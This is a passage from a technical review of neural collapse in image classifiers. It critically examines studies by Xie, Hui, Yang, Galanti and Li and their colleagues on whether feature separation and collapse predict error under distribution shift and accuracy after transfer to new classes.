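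Noise in the accuracy can also make the ratio look more useful than it is. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. When networks differ by less than that, the ratio may improve the prediction only because it uses the exact position of every feature and so estimates the same underlying accuracy with less noise. Held-out loss also varies continuously on each example, so the regression should include it as a competing predictor.

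### Separation and compactness on corrupted images

A held-out statistic that needs no labels could be useful even if it adds no information beyond accuracy, because it could estimate accuracy on unlabelled data. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They trained three ResNet variants on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. They then ran each network on test images altered by 15 or 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity.

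For each corrupted test set, they grouped the $n$ images by predicted class. Let $m_j$ be the number of images in group $j$, $\tilde\mu_j$ their mean feature and $\bar\mu$ the mean of all the features. With $k$ classes, the separation and compactness scores are

$$D=\log\frac{\sum_j m_j\|\tilde\mu_j-\bar\mu\|^2}{k-1},\qquad C=-\log\frac{\sum_j\sum_{i\in j}\|h_i-\tilde\mu_j\|^2}{n-k}$$

Separation predicted the error rate very well. A linear fit on $D$ explained an average of 97% of the variance in error on CIFAR-10, 96% on CIFAR-100 and 97% on TinyImageNet. The network's average confidence, a simpler label-free predictor, explained 92%, 94% and 73%. Compactness was largely unrelated to error in the case that Xie and colleagues plot, a ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

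The variance ratio may still be related to error, because $C$ measures spread in absolute units. If a corruption moves every feature halfway towards the overall mean, $C$ rises by log 4 and $D$ falls by log 4, but the variance ratio doesn't change. The sum $D+C$ is the logarithm of the F statistic, computed with predicted labels instead of true ones. Xie and colleagues assess the two scores separately, but the sum would be the better test of relative spread and requires no new experiments.

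Their theoretical argument also supports a relative measure. For two equally common classes, they cite a bound on the error of the best possible classifier:

$$\text{error}\le\frac{2}{4+\Delta}$$

$\Delta$ can be based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the separation between class means relative to the spread within the classes. In the two-class example with 10% errors, $\Delta$ is $1.6^2/0.36=7.1$ and the bound is 18%. The score $D$ leaves out the spread, so the bound does not explain its success, which is an empirical finding.

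Separation predicted error less well on three collections with more natural shifts, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects, where it explained about 85% of the variance. It failed on adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. When Xie and colleagues fitted the line on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and used it to predict error on adversarial ones, the mean squared error was 1.36, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for four other label-free methods. Plots of the features suggest that the attack moved images into the wrong groups and pushed the groups further apart. Groups based on predicted labels can therefore look well separated even when most predictions are wrong. With true labels and normalised features, the mean squared error fell to 0.48.

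The experiment also includes the Fréchet distance, a related measure of the shift between training and test features. It was almost the same on two corrupted test sets (223.4 and 224.0), but accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other. A shift can be large in directions that the classifier ignores, so its size alone is not enough to infer much about the number of errors.

These results show that separation can often replace accuracy when labels are missing, but not that it provides information beyond accuracy, because each regression uses one fixed network and predicts the error on the same images that supply the features. To test that, one would need many networks with known accuracy on ordinary held-out images, and would then check whether separation improves predictions of their error on the corrupted images.

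### Splitting a class into finer classes

A network can be accurate on its own classes and still lose information that another task needs. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort ten types of images into two superclasses of five, such as animals and objects. If held-out features collapse completely, even in the weak sense, every image maps to one of two feature vectors. A classifier that uses only these vectors to identify the ten original classes can do no better than pick one class for each vector, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20%.

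In general, if K equally common classes collapse onto $G$ points, the limit is $G/K$. This limit applies only if the collapse is exact, not if the features are merely very close together. Suppose the means of two superclasses are 2 apart, while two classes within a superclass have means that differ by 0.02 in another coordinate, each with a standard deviation of 0.001. The variance ratio for the superclasses is about 0.0001, which looks like complete collapse. But the boundary between the two finer classes is ten standard deviations from each mean, so a linear classifier can separate them almost perfectly.

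Hui and colleagues tested how collapse affects transfer by training networks on superclasses, saving checkpoints, and fine-tuning each one on the finer classes. For MNIST, a fully connected network first learned to distinguish odd from even digits using 1,000 images, then all ten digits using 500 others. For CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish four types of vehicle from four types of animal using 20,000 images, then all eight classes using 10,000 others. On both datasets, checkpoints with more collapse had lower accuracy after fine-tuning.

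This result is only loosely connected to the 20% limit. The plots show the training variance for the superclasses, not the held-out variance. Fine-tuning also changed the whole network, so it could recover distinctions that earlier layers still preserved. The limit for fixed features therefore doesn't apply. Hui and colleagues left out results for a linear classifier on fixed features because its accuracy was much lower.

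Collapse may not cause the lower accuracy. A checkpoint with more collapse has usually trained for longer on the superclasses, and longer training also changes the earlier layers and the size of the weights. The MNIST comparison is also noisy because it uses only 100 test images, which gives a standard error of three percentage points at 90% accuracy. Hui and colleagues also report the best test accuracy over a range of learning rates, which makes the values somewhat too high.

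### Fine structure in collapsed features

Yang and colleagues come closer to testing the limit in their experiment with five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. If each pair had collapsed to a single point on new images, accuracy on the ten original classes could not have exceeded 50%. Their linear classifier on the network's features reached over 93%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The features for test images must therefore have kept most of the differences between the two classes in each pair.

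To recover the ten classes, Yang and colleagues reduced the training features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and split each pair in two with k-means. They needed the true labels only at the end, to match clusters to classes. The fine structure was still visible after 1,000 epochs, so it was not merely a result of stopping training too early by ordinary standards.

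How much structure survives depends on the network and the classes. Yang and colleagues found it in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, and it was stronger with some learning rates and weight decay values than with others. They also trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each containing five similar classes. In one superclass of vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another, crabs overlapped with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the classes within a superclass were much better separated.

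They also prove that such structure can arise in a simple case. The data form four clusters in $d$ dimensions, two for each label, and gradient descent trains the first layer of a network with one hidden layer. After a certain number of steps, two examples from the same cluster have much more similar features than two examples from different clusters with the same label. This happens because the hidden units respond more strongly to the cluster centres than to the noise in individual examples.

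The theorem requires far more input dimensions than examples. In Yang and colleagues' example setting, a million dimensions would correspond to about 83 training examples. The theorem also describes the network after a limited number of steps, while its outputs are still small, so it doesn't rule out the clusters merging if training continued indefinitely. If new images merged in the same way, the four clusters would become two points, which would limit accuracy on the four clusters to 50%.

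### New classes alongside the old ones

Galanti and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about transfer, but they study classes absent from the network's training data, not subdivisions of its training classes. They trained networks on 5 to 60 source classes, then froze the features. For each new task, they drew five other classes, fitted a linear classifier to a few labelled images of each, and tested it on 100 more images per class.

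The CDNV on the new classes fell during training. Networks trained on more source classes had lower CDNV on the new classes and were more accurate on the new tasks, but they had higher CDNV on held-out images of their source classes. Choosing the network with the lowest held-out CDNV on its source classes would therefore tend to select the worst one for new classes.

Networks with more source classes presumably also trained on more images, so the number of classes may not be the only reason they transfer better. But the comparison still shows that held-out collapse on one set of classes is a poor way to rank networks for use on another.

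Galanti and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect collapse on new classes. Their Proposition 2 treats classes the way ordinary learning theory treats examples. If the source classes and the new classes are independent draws from the same distribution over classes, the expected CDNV of two new classes is at most the average population CDNV of the source classes plus two further terms. Both terms shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of source classes, $l$. The last one is

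$$\left(1+\frac{4H}{\Delta_{\min}}\right)\frac{2\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt l}\times\frac{v_{\max}}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

Here $H$ is the length of the longest feature, $v_{\max}$ is the largest class variance, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between any two class means, including those of the new classes. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

No pair of classes can have a CDNV above $v_{\max}/\Delta_{\min}^2$, so this term is informative only if the factor in front is less than 1. Two class means can be at most $2H$ apart, which makes the expression in parentheses at least 3. At 95% confidence, the factor can then fall below 1 only with at least 108 source classes, almost twice as many as in the largest experiment. The proposition therefore explains why more source classes should help, but not why 60 are enough.

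The bound also doesn't apply to the superclass example. If two of the finer classes share a point, $\Delta_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite. The finer classes are also parts of the source classes rather than being drawn independently of them.

In a follow-up paper, *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), Galanti, György and Hutter acknowledge that the assumptions they previously made about the features can be hard to justify in practice. They replace the claim that collapse carries over to new classes with a weaker claim about the error of the nearest-class-centre rule when only a few labelled examples are available. They still assume that source and new classes come independently from one distribution, and describe their bounds as typically loose.

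### Measuring collapse on the new task

Li and colleagues measured the pseudo-inverse metric on a new task's training images before the network had learned from them. This is a held-out measurement for a network with fixed features, although the images come from a different dataset. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of augmentation and adversarial training, then fitted linear classifiers for four other datasets. A lower metric on CIFAR-10 was correlated with higher accuracy on all four datasets. They found a similar relationship in public networks trained on ImageNet, and between the layers of a single network.

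For their CIFAR-100 networks, Li and colleagues report a weaker correlation between collapse and accuracy when they measured both on the same dataset than when they used collapse on CIFAR-10 to predict accuracy on aircraft, textures and pets. Using the same dataset should, if anything, strengthen the correlation, so the CIFAR-10 value may partly reflect the general quality of a network's features, which accuracy on CIFAR-10 might capture equally well.

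They do compare the metric with training accuracy as a predictor of test accuracy. They fitted linear classifiers on several datasets, using fixed features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Across the datasets, the metric was correlated with test accuracy, but training accuracy had no obvious correlation with test accuracy. This supports using the metric when all the labelled images are needed for training. But training accuracy is a weak baseline, because a linear classifier can fit a small training set almost perfectly. Accuracy on labelled images set aside from training would be a stronger baseline. The datasets also differ in difficulty and number of classes, and either could affect both the metric and the test accuracy.

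Once the network has trained on the new images, the metric measures training collapse again and can stop correlating with accuracy. Li and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to several datasets by training only a linear classifier, the classifier and one intermediate layer, or the whole network. The table shows the metric on the new training images and the test accuracy for two of the datasets.

| What they trained | CIFAR-100 metric | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Pets metric | Pets accuracy |
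|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 18.40 | 65.4% | 1.49 | 90.9% |
| One layer and classifier | 3.44 | 79.1% | 0.56 | 92.0% |
| Whole network | 0.06 | 79.6% | 0.12 | 86.3% |

On CIFAR-100, training the whole network instead of one layer lowered the metric by a factor of 57 but improved accuracy by only half a percentage point. On the pets dataset, training the whole network gave the lowest metric and the lowest accuracy, probably because the network overfitted the training images.

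### How collapse can both help and harm transfer

Reductions in spread can differ in their effect on transfer, so the transfer results need not contradict each other. In an invented example, four equally common groups of images have mean features at $(1,s)$, $(1,-s)$, $(-1,s)$ and $(-1,-s)$, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The source labels separate left from right, and the new task separates top from bottom. The source column of the table shows the variance ratio that Hui and colleagues use, and the next column shows the pseudo-inverse metric that Li and colleagues use.

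| Features | $s$ | $\sigma$ | Source variance ratio | New-task metric | New-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Less noise | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.02 | almost 100% |
| Top and bottom closer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 12.5 | 58% |

Removing noise and moving the top and bottom groups together both reduce the source ratio, but removing noise makes the new task easier, while moving the groups together makes it harder. The source ratio counts both kinds of variation as spread within a source class, so it can't distinguish between the two changes. The new-task metric distinguishes between them because it uses the new task's labels.

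Longer training on superclasses may mostly bring the finer classes together, which would explain Hui and colleagues' result. Learning more source classes forces a network to preserve more distinctions, some of which are likely to be useful for new classes, as Galanti and colleagues found. Neither study measured the two kinds of spread separately, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Li and colleagues found signs of both effects when they measured collapse on the source data. Among their ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-100, networks with more spread on the source training set transferred better to CIFAR-10, but only until the metric reached about 1. In another set of experiments, the benefit continued beyond 2. They suggest that moderate spread reflects useful variety within each class, whereas very high spread means the network does not separate its classes. In the extreme case, an untrained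 network has widely spread features that transfer poorly. Because the turning point differed between experiments, no single value of source collapse can be used to pick the best network for transfer.
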